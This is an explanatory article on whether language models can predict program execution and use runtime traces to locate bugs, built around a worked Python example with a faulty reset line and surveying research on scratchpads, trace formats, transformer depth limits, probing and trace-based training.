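# Reasoning about program execution in language models: predicting runtime behaviour and using it to locate bugs

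## Programs, their states and their execution traces

A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is program code, and coding assistants built on these models now write and repair software. Source code is only the text of a program. When a computer runs it, lines execute in some order, variables take on values that can change, and the program ends with an answer or a failure. Can a language model predict what will happen from the source code alone? When a program gives a wrong answer, does information about the run help the model find and correct the mistake?

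A language model that writes code well cannot necessarily predict a program's runtime behaviour or use it to locate bugs. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) observed that developers of language models typically treat code like any other text in the first phase of training, so the model learns to predict it line by line from top to bottom. The team thought this insufficient because a programmer also has to understand what each line does to the variables when it runs.

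### A function with one wrong line

The Python function below should return the length of the longest run of equal neighbours in a non-empty list. For [1,1,2,2,2], it should return 3, because the longest run is the three 2s.

```
1  def longest_run(xs):
2      best = cur = 1
3      for i in range(1, len(xs)):
4          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
5              cur += 1
6          else:
7              cur = 0
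8          best = max(best, cur)
9      return best
```

The loop goes through the list from the second element to the last. The variable `cur` holds the length of the current run and `best` the greatest length so far. When an element equals the one before it, line 5 adds one to `cur`. When it differs, a new run begins and line 7 resets `cur`. Line 7 is wrong. It should set `cur` to 1 because a new run already has one element.

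The function's input is the list, and its output is the value it returns. Control flow is the order in which lines execute, which here depends on the loop in line 3 and the condition in line 4. The program state at a given moment consists of the values of all live variables and the current position in the code. A variable is live while its value can still affect what the program does. An execution trace is the ordered record of the lines a program executed and the state after each.

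The table gives the full trace for [1,1,2,2,2]. Its last two columns show the values `cur` and `best` would have if line 7 were correct. The list never changes, so the table omits it.

| Step | Line | What happens | `i` | `cur` | `best` | `cur` if correct | `best` if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | both counts start at 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | loop begins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
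| 3 | 4 | 1 equals 1: true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | `cur` goes up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | larger of 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | next element | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 equals 1: false | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | `cur` resets | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | larger of 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | next element | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 equals 2: true | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
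| 12 | 5 | `cur` goes up | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 8 | larger of 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | next element | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 equals 2: true | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 5 | `cur` goes up | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 17 | 8 | larger of 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 18 | 3 | no elements left | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 19 | 9 | returns 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The function returns 2 instead of 3. Control flow is the same in both versions, and only the values differ. `cur` becomes wrong at step 8, but `best` doesn't become wrong until step 17. The eight lines that run in between work correctly on a wrong value.

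Short code can have a very long trace. The nine-line program took nineteen steps, and on a list of *n* elements it takes 4(*n* − 1) + 3 steps, or 3,999 for a thousand elements. One program in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a benchmark for language models, runs its loop five times on one input and 1,002 times on another.

Recording a trace is routine. Python's documentation describes a hook, `settrace`, that lets a programmer register a function for the interpreter (the software that runs Python code) to call whenever the program enters a function, is about to run a line, is about to return, or hits an exception. Because the call for a line comes before the line runs, the effect of line 7 at step 8 is visible only in the call for step 9. Debuggers, which pause a running program so that a person can inspect its state, use the same hook. Beck,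 Gehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* that developers rarely go through every line with a debugger. They stop at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and step through the relevant part.

Trace recorders also differ in what they store. The Meta team recorded local variables but not global variables or effects outside the program, and wrote an ellipsis for any value that had not changed since the previous step.

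### From fault to failure

The wrong code in line 7 is the fault, and the wrong answer, 2, is the failure that reveals it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the tester expects. For instance, `assert longest_run([1,1,2,2,2]) == 3` raises an exception if the two sides differ.

Many tests would miss this fault. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990), which built on earlier work by Larry Morell, set out three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. The program must execute the fault, the fault must make the state incorrect (infection), and the incorrect state must lead to incorrect output (propagation). *PIE* (Voas, 1992), named for propagation, infection and execution, turned these conditions into a technique for estimating how likely each one is.

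On [1,1,1], all the elements are equal, so line 7 never runs and the function correctly returns 3. On [1,1,2], line 7 runs at the last element and sets `cur` to 0 instead of 1, which is an infected state. The function still returns the right answer, because line 8 takes the larger of 2 and `cur`, which is 2 whether `cur` is 0 or 1. On [1,1,2,2,2], the miscounted run is also the longest, so the function returns the wrong count, 2 instead of 3. The function fails exactly when a later run is longer than the first, and its answer is then one too small.

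This fault infects the state every time it executes, since 0 is never the right value there, but not all faults do. Voas describes a line that should compute `x mod 10000000`, where `x` is nearly always below 100, so many wrong constants would usually give the same state. He also describes a program that outputs `x*y`, where `y` is almost always zero, so a wrong `x` rarely changes the output.

He wanted to find the places in a program where a fault could hide, so he treated the conditions as probabilities. For `longest_run`, these can be found by counting. There are 32 lists of five elements that contain only 1s and 2s. Thirty of them execute line 7, all thirty infect the state, and sixteen produce a wrong answer. Testing one of the 32 lists at random would therefore expose the fault half the time.

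Nobody knows in advance where the fault is in real software, so the estimates have to come from experiments on the program. In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller estimate infection by making small changes to a line and counting how often the state after it changes. If 345 of 1,000 executions produce a different state, the estimate is 0.345. To estimate propagation, they stop the program, put a random value into one variable, let the program continue, and see whether the output changes.

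A run like [1,1,2], which executes the fault but still gives the right output, is an example of coincidental correctness. According to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), this leads people to overestimate a program's reliability and weakens methods that locate faults from which lines the tests execute.

How often an infected state fails to show in the output depends on where the output is observed. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) measured this for 386 real bugs from open-source projects and found a rate of 0% at the level of single methods. For 132 of the bugs, the study could also run inputs through a whole program, and the rate there was 11.4%, probably because a wrong value has more chances to disappear on a longer route to the output. `longest_run` is unusual next to those methods, since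 fourteen of its thirty infected runs return the right answer.

An infection can fail to reach the output in more than one way. In an example from the same study, a line computes `3 * x` where it should compute `2 + x`. With an input of 5 the state holds 15 instead of 7, but the program then takes the remainder after division by 4, which is 3 in both cases, so the state is correct again. On [1,1,2], `cur` still has the wrong value, 0, when the function returns, but it is no longer live. A check on the returned value would therefore miss the fault, while a check on `cur` just before line 9 would catch it. Jahangirova and colleagues concluded that tests of whole systems should check intermediate values too.

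Voas uses "error" for the programmer's mental mistake, but Ammann and Offutt, whose definitions *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises, use it for the incorrect internal state. Ammann and Offutt also add a fourth condition, revealability: the tester must be able to observe the incorrect part of the final state. A test that checked only whether `longest_run` returns a positive number would pass on all three inputs.

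### Crashes and assertion failures

Suppose line 7 were right but line 3 read `range(1, len(xs) + 1)`. On [1,1,2,2,2] the loop would reach `i` = 5, line 4 would try to read an element that does not exist, and the interpreter would stop the program with an exception, which is called a crash. The error message would name line 4, which runs one step after line 3 gives `i` its bad value.

The actual fault in line 7 breaks no rule of the language. The program finishes, and the only sign of trouble is that 2 does not equal 3. This is an assertion failure, a test failure in which the program runs to the end but gives a wrong result. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) relates the difference between crashes and assertion failures to Voas's conditions. When a program crashes, the interpreter usually stops it as soon as the state goes wrong, so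 the error message points near the fault. With an assertion failure, the wrong state has already reached the output, and the message names the same line in the test wherever the fault is.

Even knowing the wrong return value may not narrow down the fault much. If line 7 is corrected but the loop stops one element early, with `range(1, len(xs) - 1)`, the function again returns 2 for [1,1,2,2,2], so the test produces the same message for both faults. But the trace of the line 7 fault has `cur` = 0 at step 8, while the trace of the loop fault ends four steps sooner.

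### Where a model can get information about a run

One way is to simulate the run. The model reads the source code and the input and describes what the program would do, without executing it. It may go line by line, like the table, or give only the final answer. Beck and colleagues note that a model, unlike a real debugger, can simulate a program that is incomplete or that nobody can run. But any value in the simulation may be wrong, and an error at one step carries into later steps, which is partly why long simulated runs fail.

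Fine-tuning and reasoning modes can both change how well a model simulates a program's execution. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on more specialised examples, such as recorded traces. Beck and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained a much smaller one from scratch on the same kind of data. In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate text before it answers, which lets it work through the steps.

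The model can also read a recorded trace. A tool runs the program, records the values and places them in the model's prompt. Adnan and Kuhn describe this as replacing simulation with lookup. The values are correct for that run, but the method requires a program that runs and an input on which it fails. The model must still recognise the bad value. Nothing in the row for step 8 marks the 0 as a mistake, and a reader who did not know what `cur` was for would miss it.

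Finally, the model can execute the program. This takes a coding agent, a language model in a loop with tools for reading, editing and usually running code. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent inspects the code, proposes a patch (a change to the existing code), runs the tests and revises. In 7,745 public records of agents working on real bug reports, Lin, Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task, with averages for different agents and models ranging from 2 to 19. An agent can choose its own inputs, so it could try [1,1,1] and [1,1,2] after the failing list and compare the results. But it has to wait for the program, process output that may be long, and have a working installation of the project and its dependencies.

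An agent with these tools still simulates code whenever it reads a function and decides what the function does without running it. A score for the whole agent therefore mixes the model's own predictions with what it learned from execution. To measure the predictions separately, *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* gives models only the source code and the input, with tools and code execution disabled.

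## How a language model can work out what a program does

A model predicting a program's output without tools can answer immediately, write out the program state after each line, or reason about the code in ordinary language. These methods differ greatly in how much computation the model can use.

Most language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer updates these representations, using those of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model adds one new token to the text and runs through the layers again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. A model with thirty layers therefore does thirty rounds of processing before its next token, however many steps the program in the prompt takes to run.

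### Answering at once

In direct prediction, the model writes the answer first. Given the code of `longest_run` and the text `longest_run([1,1,2,2,2]) ==`, it must produce `2` in a single pass, without writing down the values of `cur` along the way. The function's name and the shape of its loop both suggest 3, the true length of the longest run. To get 2, the model has to account for the 0 in line 7 and the fact that the longest run comes after the reset.

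Neural networks learned to predict the output of simple programs well before today's language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network with about 2.5 million parameters. It read each program from left to right, one character at a time, keeping a memory of what it had read, and then wrote the printed number one digit at a time. The programs used arithmetic, variables, `if` and single loops. One starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and prints 25,011.

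The network learned best when training combined gradually harder programs with a random mix of easy and hard ones. Trained this way, it reached 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers. The accuracy figures overstate how well the network would do unaided, because Zaremba and Sutskever gave it the correct earlier digits each time it predicted the next one, so an early mistake could not affect later digits.

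### Writing out each state

A scratchpad gives the model room for intermediate results. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, had a model write each line as it ran, followed by the values of the local variables. In their format, steps 7 to 9 of the run on [1,1,2,2,2] look like this:

```
state: {"xs": [1, 1, 2, 2, 2], "best": 2, "cur": 2, "i": 2}
line:          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
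state: {"xs": [1, 1, 2, 2, 2], "best": 2, "cur": 2, "i": 2}
line:              cur = 0
state: {"xs": [1, 1, 2, 2, 2], "best": 2, "cur": 0, "i": 2}
line:          best = max(best, cur)
state: {"xs": [1, 1, 2, 2, 2], "best": 2, "cur": 0, "i": 2}
```

To write the state after `cur = 0`, the model copies the previous state and changes one number. For the next line, it compares two numbers that are already in the text. After nineteen such steps, the trace ends with the returned value, 2.

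Nye and colleagues suggested several reasons why writing out intermediate values should help a model predict what a program does. The model writes more tokens for a longer program, so it does more computation. Earlier values stay in the text, where the model can look them up. Writing a value down also makes the model commit to it, which should stop small inaccuracies inside the network from building up.

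Nye and colleagues tested this on a model with 137 billion parameters. On 200 small synthetic programs, the model reached 20% accuracy when fine-tuned to answer directly and 41.5% when fine-tuned to write traces in a scratchpad. On programs written by people, the scratchpad did worse at first. With only 374 training tasks, the direct version solved 10.3% of the test tasks (getting all three outputs right) and the scratchpad version solved 5.1%. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them, and trained on the results. The scratchpad version rose to 17.3% and the direct version fell to 5.1%. Traces from other sources raised the scratchpad version to 26.6%. The figures for programs written by people cover only the 212 of 500 test tasks whose traces fitted into 512 tokens.

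Part of the gain could come from the extra information in the training traces, whether or not the model writes steps when it answers. Nye and colleagues tested this on long addition by training a model with a scratchpad and then training it to answer directly. The scratchpad training gave no significant benefit, so for addition, at least, the model seems to need to write the steps when it answers.

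Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) later compared both routes in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, by fine-tuning the same 8-billion-parameter model either on outputs alone or on traces. They tested it on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with inputs. The model predicted 37.8% of outputs correctly before fine-tuning, 49.3% after fine-tuning on outputs alone, and 78.7% after fine-tuning on traces. The entire trace was right in only 75.5% of cases, so in about 3% of cases the output was right despite a mistake in the trace. Wrong intermediate values in a predicted trace, like infected states in a real run, do not always affect the output.

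### Reasoning in ordinary language

In a reasoning mode, the text before the answer has no fixed format. The model can still go line by line, but it can also reason about the program as a person would. For the example, it might replace the nineteen states with one sentence saying that the first run has two elements, that later runs start counting from 0, so the run of three counts as two, and that the larger of 2 and 2 is 2.

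A summary saves work but can miss details that a line-by-line trace has to deal with explicitly. For example, "the loop counts each run and keeps the longest" skips line 7 and leads to an answer of 3.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses by skipping steps. They trained versions of their model that keep a single record of the current state and update it, instead of writing out the whole history. The version that moved one line at a time got 96.3% of individual states completely right, compared with 79.0% for a version that could skip up to ten lines ahead. On CRUXEval, the skipping version needed 2.9 predictions per function instead of 8.3, but got 60.8% of outputs right instead of 73.3%. Skipping is more attractive on very long runs, where writing every state may be impractical. On one task with about 14,000 steps, it cut the number of predictions to about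 1,500.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step of a simulated run right with probability *a*, independently of the other steps, it gets all *T* steps right with probability *a*^*T*. Adnan and Kuhn give the example of 98% accuracy over 50 steps, which gives about a 36% chance of a correct simulation. The table applies this formula to the nineteen steps of the example run, the 3,999 steps that `longest_run` takes on a thousand elements, and a loop with 1,002 iterations like the one in the benchmark program mentioned earlier.

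| Accuracy per step | 19 steps | 50 steps | 1,002 steps | 3,999 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 68% | 36% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90% | 67% |

To have a 90% chance of tracing all 1,002 iterations correctly, the model needs about 99.99% accuracy on each, or roughly one mistake in 9,500 iterations. If every iteration runs four lines, as in `longest_run`, it needs about 99.997% accuracy on each line.

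The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, that the model never corrects itself, and that it has to go through every step. These assumptions are sometimes close to true. The one-line-at-a-time model above had 96.3% accuracy per state and needed 8.3 steps on average, so the formula predicts 73%, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured 73.3%. They also trained a version that followed the smaller instructions that Python translates each line into. It had 98.8% accuracy per state and averaged 38.8 steps, so the formula predicts 63%, but they measured 73.5%.

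The formula assumes the same error rate at every step, which can make it far too pessimistic about longer traces. In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked models to write complete traces of synthetic programs that used only very simple operations. The prompt included four correct traces of the same program on other inputs. Llama 3.1 70B, answering without a reasoning mode, got 58.2% of traces entirely right when they averaged 13 steps, 40.4% at 80 steps and 34.6% at 246. If the error rate were constant, 58.2% at 13 steps would fall to about 4% at 80 steps and almost zero at 246. The most likely explanation is that programs differ in difficulty, so the model follows some almost flawlessly and goes wrong early in others.

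Accuracy still fell as traces got longer for every model that Sun and colleagues tested, including those with a reasoning mode. One of these, QwQ-32B, fell from over 95% on the shortest traces to 82% on the longest. But its mistakes varied between attempts, so taking the most common trace out of 31 attempts raised its overall accuracy from 86.6% to 96.1%.

A model can also avoid most of the steps by finding a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop returns to its start. In `longest_run`, `best` always equals the larger of two numbers: the length of the first run so far, and one less than the length of the longest later run so far. For a list of 600 sevens followed by 400 nines, the function therefore returns the larger of 600 and 399, so one comparison replaces 3,999 steps. A closed formula works similarly, as when `920 * 8` replaces eight additions in Zaremba and Sutskever's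 program. The number of steps then hardly matters, but the prediction depends on the invariant or formula being correct.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Direct prediction has another limit, which would remain even if the model never made a careless mistake. Researchers usually study it with permutation tracking. Five variables hold five different values, each line swaps two of them, for example `a, c = c, a`, and the model must predict which value each variable holds at the end. Each swap is easy to follow, but the order matters, and missing one can change the answer.

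A transformer can combine swaps in parallel instead of going through them one by one. One layer can merge neighbouring swaps into pairs, the next can merge pairs into groups of four, and so on, so ten layers could cover 1,024 swaps. But the number of layers needed still grows with the length of the list, and a given transformer has a fixed number.

A cleverer method probably doesn't exist, for a reason given in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024). A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of levels can handle however long the input. Tracking five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can track five objects through lists of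 every length. The argument doesn't rule out a large model getting ten or fifty swaps right.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the limit for small transformers. Their models had to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Without written steps, models with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110, even though training had shown them the correct running result at every position. Models that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement were right every time on lists of up to 128, the longest tested.

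When He and colleagues replaced these written results with filler text, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing, so extra tokens didn't help without the results they had recorded. Models that wrote only some of the running results also did no better than guessing. Depth can't fully explain this, since a four-layer model could combine about 30 rearrangements with no written steps. Training may have failed to find a solution.

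*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any machine that has a fixed set of states and updates once per symbol, including one that tracks permutations. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

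Those constructions imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that has to move along a tape to reach its data, so they are inefficient for ordinary programs. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, showed how to simulate programs directly, including access to any location in memory. A program that runs for *t* steps then needs roughly *t* log² *t* tokens, whereas the older constructions could need *t*². All these results concern idealised transformers and show only that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find. Larger models are far from reliable at this kind of task. When He and colleagues described the same rearrangement task in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of problems with four rearrangements and 29% with eight, even though it could write out its reasoning.

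Many programs do not shuffle values in this way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts assignments by how hard they are to track. The easiest are constants, followed by variables that the program overwrites with new values, variables that it updates from their old values, and finally swaps. `longest_run` overwrites a variable with `cur = 0` and updates it from its old value with `cur += 1`. An idealised transformer with enough numerical precision can handle everything except general swaps in one pass, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

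The same paper's benchmark, StateBench, tested four commercial models from 2026: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well on constants and overwritten variables. On self-updating variables and swaps, they fell to the level of guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. For self-updating variables, this is far below the idealised theoretical result.

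The model's architecture also matters. In the same study, small transformers trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments did not fully learn swaps even at those lengths. Networks with a recurrent component did, and they stayed accurate or nearly accurate on the three easier kinds of assignment for lists of up to 64,000. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses permutation tracking, written as Python assignments, to test a model trained to predict the state after each line.

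### What happens between the layers

Researchers have also studied the representations between a model's input and output, mainly with two techniques. In probing, they train a small classifier to read some piece of information, such as the final answer, from the representation at one layer. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present there. In patching, they replace a representation with one from a run on a different input. If the output changes, the model uses that representation.

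Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, applied both to models trained on permutation tracking. They found no evidence that the models simulated the rearrangements one at a time from layer to layer. Some models merged neighbouring rearrangements into larger and larger groups, much like the method described above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then used merging to choose among the rest. The latter models seemed to have trouble merging robustly. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance during training.

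In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen models short Python programs whose answer was a single digit and required them to answer immediately. At each layer, the researchers used a probe to try to read the answer. They also copied the last token's representation into a second prompt that contained the question but no code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. If the model produced the right digit, the model itself could use the information in that representation.

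The answer usually became readable well before the model could use it. The gap averaged 10.7 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, about 38% of the model's depth, and ranged from 24% to 42% of depth across the sixteen models.

The model sometimes had a usable answer at an earlier layer but still gave a wrong one. This happened in 25.4% of arithmetic programs with two operations and 47.5% of those with four. In such cases, putting the earlier representation back into a later layer restored the right answer 47.8% of the time on average, which suggests that later layers had damaged the answer.

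Nested function calls caused a different problem. Going from one level of calls to three reduced the share of programs whose answer became usable and survived from 61.1% to 2.5%, mostly because fewer answers became usable at all. When Chen and colleagues wrote a loop out as separate statements, the answer became readable at about the same layer but more often failed to become usable.

Probing has well-known weaknesses. A probe is trained on correct answers, so it may learn part of the task itself, and it may pick up information that the model does not use. Chen and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe was right. With only ten possible digits and many layers, the probe is bound to be right early by chance in some cases, although their main findings held when they required two or three correct layers in a row.

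Finding the answer inside a model also does not show how the model reached it. If a probe found the answer 2 for `longest_run` halfway through a model's layers, the model might have represented `cur` as 0 at step 8, or it might have arrived at 2 some other way. To find out, researchers would have to probe for the intermediate values and then patch them to see whether the answer changed. The study by Chen and colleagues also covers only short programs with one-digit answers, so its findings may not carry over to models that write out a long trace before answering.

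## Training models on recorded traces

The scratchpad model of Nye and colleagues beat direct prediction on human-written programs only after training on traces of about 17,000 extra programs, and later teams used far more. Traces are convenient training data because running a program produces them automatically, and nobody needs to know what the program should have done. For example, `longest_run` produces a usable trace even though its line 7 is wrong.

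### From source code to training examples

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues call their method Execution Tuning. They took functions from a large collection of Python code and kept each function's imports and helper functions so that it could run.

Each function also needs inputs to run on. They took these from tests written by a small language model, Llama 3 8B, and added more by fuzzing, which automatically generates varied, partly random inputs. They threw out inputs that caused runtime errors, so the training data contained no runs that ended in a crash. They filtered the rest by line coverage and by how similar the tests were to each other. For `longest_run`, [1,1,2] and [3,3,4] execute the same lines in the same order, so a second trace would add little. This left about 300,000 functions with an average of six inputs each, or more than 1.5 million runs.

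Python's `settrace` hook then recorded the runs. The recorder followed calls into helper functions in the same file, but not into imported libraries or functions written in C. Line 8 of the example calls `max`, which is written in C, so the trace shows only its result.

The recorder then has to turn every value into text, usually Python's printed form. This works well for numbers and short lists, but Beck and colleagues found it impractical for very large or complex objects, which are common in real software.

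Meta's *CWM* used a similar pipeline on a much larger scale. It traced more than 120 million functions, the tests of more than 21,000 packaged repositories, and a language model's correct and incorrect solutions to programming contest problems. It dropped contest traces with more than 10,000 line events or more than a megabyte of data, and 33,000 of the 262,000 solutions remained.

Two other teams produced traces without the hook. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) wanted traces in 14 programming languages for *CodeAlchemy*, so they had a language model insert into each program 15 to 25 statements that print its state as it runs. They ran each program three times and dropped it if the traces were empty or differed between runs, which left 1.3 million of 4 million files. In *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*, Eguchi and Akiba wrote their own Python interpreter,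 which prints a detailed trace for the model to learn to reproduce.

Each training example contains the source code, the input and then the trace, which the model learns to predict token by token like any other text.

### What each format costs and hides

A trace can be many times longer than the program, so its format matters. The scratchpad format repeats every variable at every step. A much shorter format comes from Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024), in *NExT*, who put the values into comments next to the code. In their style, the run on [1,1,2,2,2] looks like this:

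```
def longest_run(xs):                # (0) xs=[1, 1, 2, 2, 2]
    best = cur = 1                  # (1) best=1; cur=1
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):     # (2) i=1; (5) i=2; (7) i=3; (9) i=4
        if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
            cur += 1                # (3) cur=2; (8) cur=1; (10) cur=2
        else:
            cur = 0                 # (6) cur=0
        best = max(best, cur)       # (4) best=2
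    return best                     # (11) __return__=2
```

The numbers show the order of the changes. A line that runs without changing anything gets no number, so a reader has to infer from the gaps when line 8 ran again and left `best` at 2. In longer loops, Ni and colleagues replace the middle iterations with an ellipsis, which can remove the iteration in which a value first becomes wrong. In their set of repair problems, 95% of examples fit into about 2,000 tokens in this format, compared with 60% in the scratchpad format.

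The table compares six formats, using step 8 of the example, where line 7 sets `cur` to 0.

| Format | Step 8 | Cost | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | all four variables, with `cur` = 0 | grows with the number of steps and of variables | no local values |
| Changed variables only | `cur` = 0 | grows with the number of steps | unchanged values, which the model must find further up |
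| One overwritten state | all four variables, replacing those of step 7 | stays short, but needs a separate prediction for each step | everything that happened earlier |
| Inline comments | a comment on line 7 | lowest of the formats that keep a history | the middle of long loops, and lines that change nothing |
| Natural language | "the elements differ, so `cur` resets to 0" | highest per program in the comparison below | whatever the writer leaves out |
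| Bytecode | load 0, then store it in `cur` | several times as many steps | no local values, and it adds temporary ones |

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, converted one set of bug-fixing examples into several of these formats, so their token counts are comparable. The examples took 12.5 million tokens without traces, 19.6 million with inline comments, 23.3 million with changed variables only, 23.8 million with unchanged variables included, and 32 million with explanations in natural language. Leaving out unchanged variables reduced the count only slightly, probably because short functions have few variables.

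An overwritten state may not identify the current loop iteration. In a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')`, for example, a state where the loop variable is `'a'` could belong to the first iteration or the last. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore added a counter for each loop to the state.

Unlike a recorded trace, a natural-language explanation can skip repeated steps and describe what the steps mean. The Meta team had another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite recorded traces as explanations, and kept the 75 million function explanations that ended with the right output. That check would miss a wrong statement in the middle of an explanation.

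Python translates each line of code into smaller instructions called bytecode. Many of these put values on a stack, a temporary store, or take them off it. For `cur += 1`, the model would write separate steps to load `cur`, load 1, add them and store the result.

### What Execution Tuning achieved

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The model scored 49.3% on CRUXEval when trained on outputs alone, 78.7% when trained on full-state traces, and 79.7% when the traces recorded only changed variables. GPT-4 led the benchmark's public ranking at the time with 82%.

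Training mostly taught the model to keep track of values. When asked for the program's state after one more line, the model named the right next line 53.8% of the time and got the variables right 26.9% of the time before training. After training, these figures were 99.5% and 97.7%.

The team also tested just under 100 functions with nested loops from MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. Runs of these functions were about seven times as long as those in CRUXEval, and the format made more difference:

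| Training format | CRUXEval outputs | MBPP functions with nested loops |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Full state | 78.7% | 64.5% |
| Changed variables only | 79.7% | 77.4% |
| One overwritten state | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| Bytecode, one overwritten state | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Bytecode helped on MBPP because it splits calculations into easier pieces. It hardly helped on CRUXEval, where most mistakes involved finding a position in a string or predicting what a built-in string method returns. A call to such a method is a single instruction, so bytecode doesn't split it into smaller steps.

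The overwritten state did worse on CRUXEval for a related reason. A model with the full history can find the next character of a string by moving one place on from the previous step, but a model with only the current state has to count from the beginning each time.

### Runs of 14,000 steps

Overwriting the state helps on long runs, because a model that writes out the whole history eventually reaches its token limit. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, but 14,000 steps would take 280,000 tokens even at 20 tokens each. With an overwritten state, the model reads only the source code and the current state at each step, so its input stays about the same length throughout.

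The team tested this on three functions whose runs can be arbitrarily long. One counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 in the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one. The second is a four-bit binary counter. The third computes Fibonacci numbers. On the first two, with nine inputs each, the results were:

| Method | Collatz | Binary counter |
|---|---|---|
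| Output only | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Full state | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Changed variables only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| One overwritten state | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The longest success was the counter with an input of 3,038, which took 14,055 correct predictions in a row. Under the simple formula from the previous section, a 50% chance of this requires about 99.995% accuracy per step, far above the 96.3% that the same model reached on CRUXEval. A binary counter repeats the same few steps, which are probably much easier to predict than average. The result also comes from one run on one input, and the model failed on a smaller input, 2,620.

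Skipping steps worked less well here. The version that could skip lines chose the jump it was most confident in. It solved the same eight inputs on the Collatz function with 39% of the steps, but only one input of nine on the counter. The reduction from about 14,000 predictions to about 1,500 in the previous section came from a search that could compare the model's predictions with the true states, which someone who needs a prediction does not have.

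### A trace or an explanation?

Meta introduced traces at a much earlier stage of training. Its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code, then on 5 trillion more, of which 30% was new material, mainly execution traces and records of coding agents at work. Meta then fine-tuned the model and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

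The finished model predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote a full trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Reasoning in language made roughly half as many errors as writing a trace but used more than twice as many tokens, with an average of 1,164 compared with 497.

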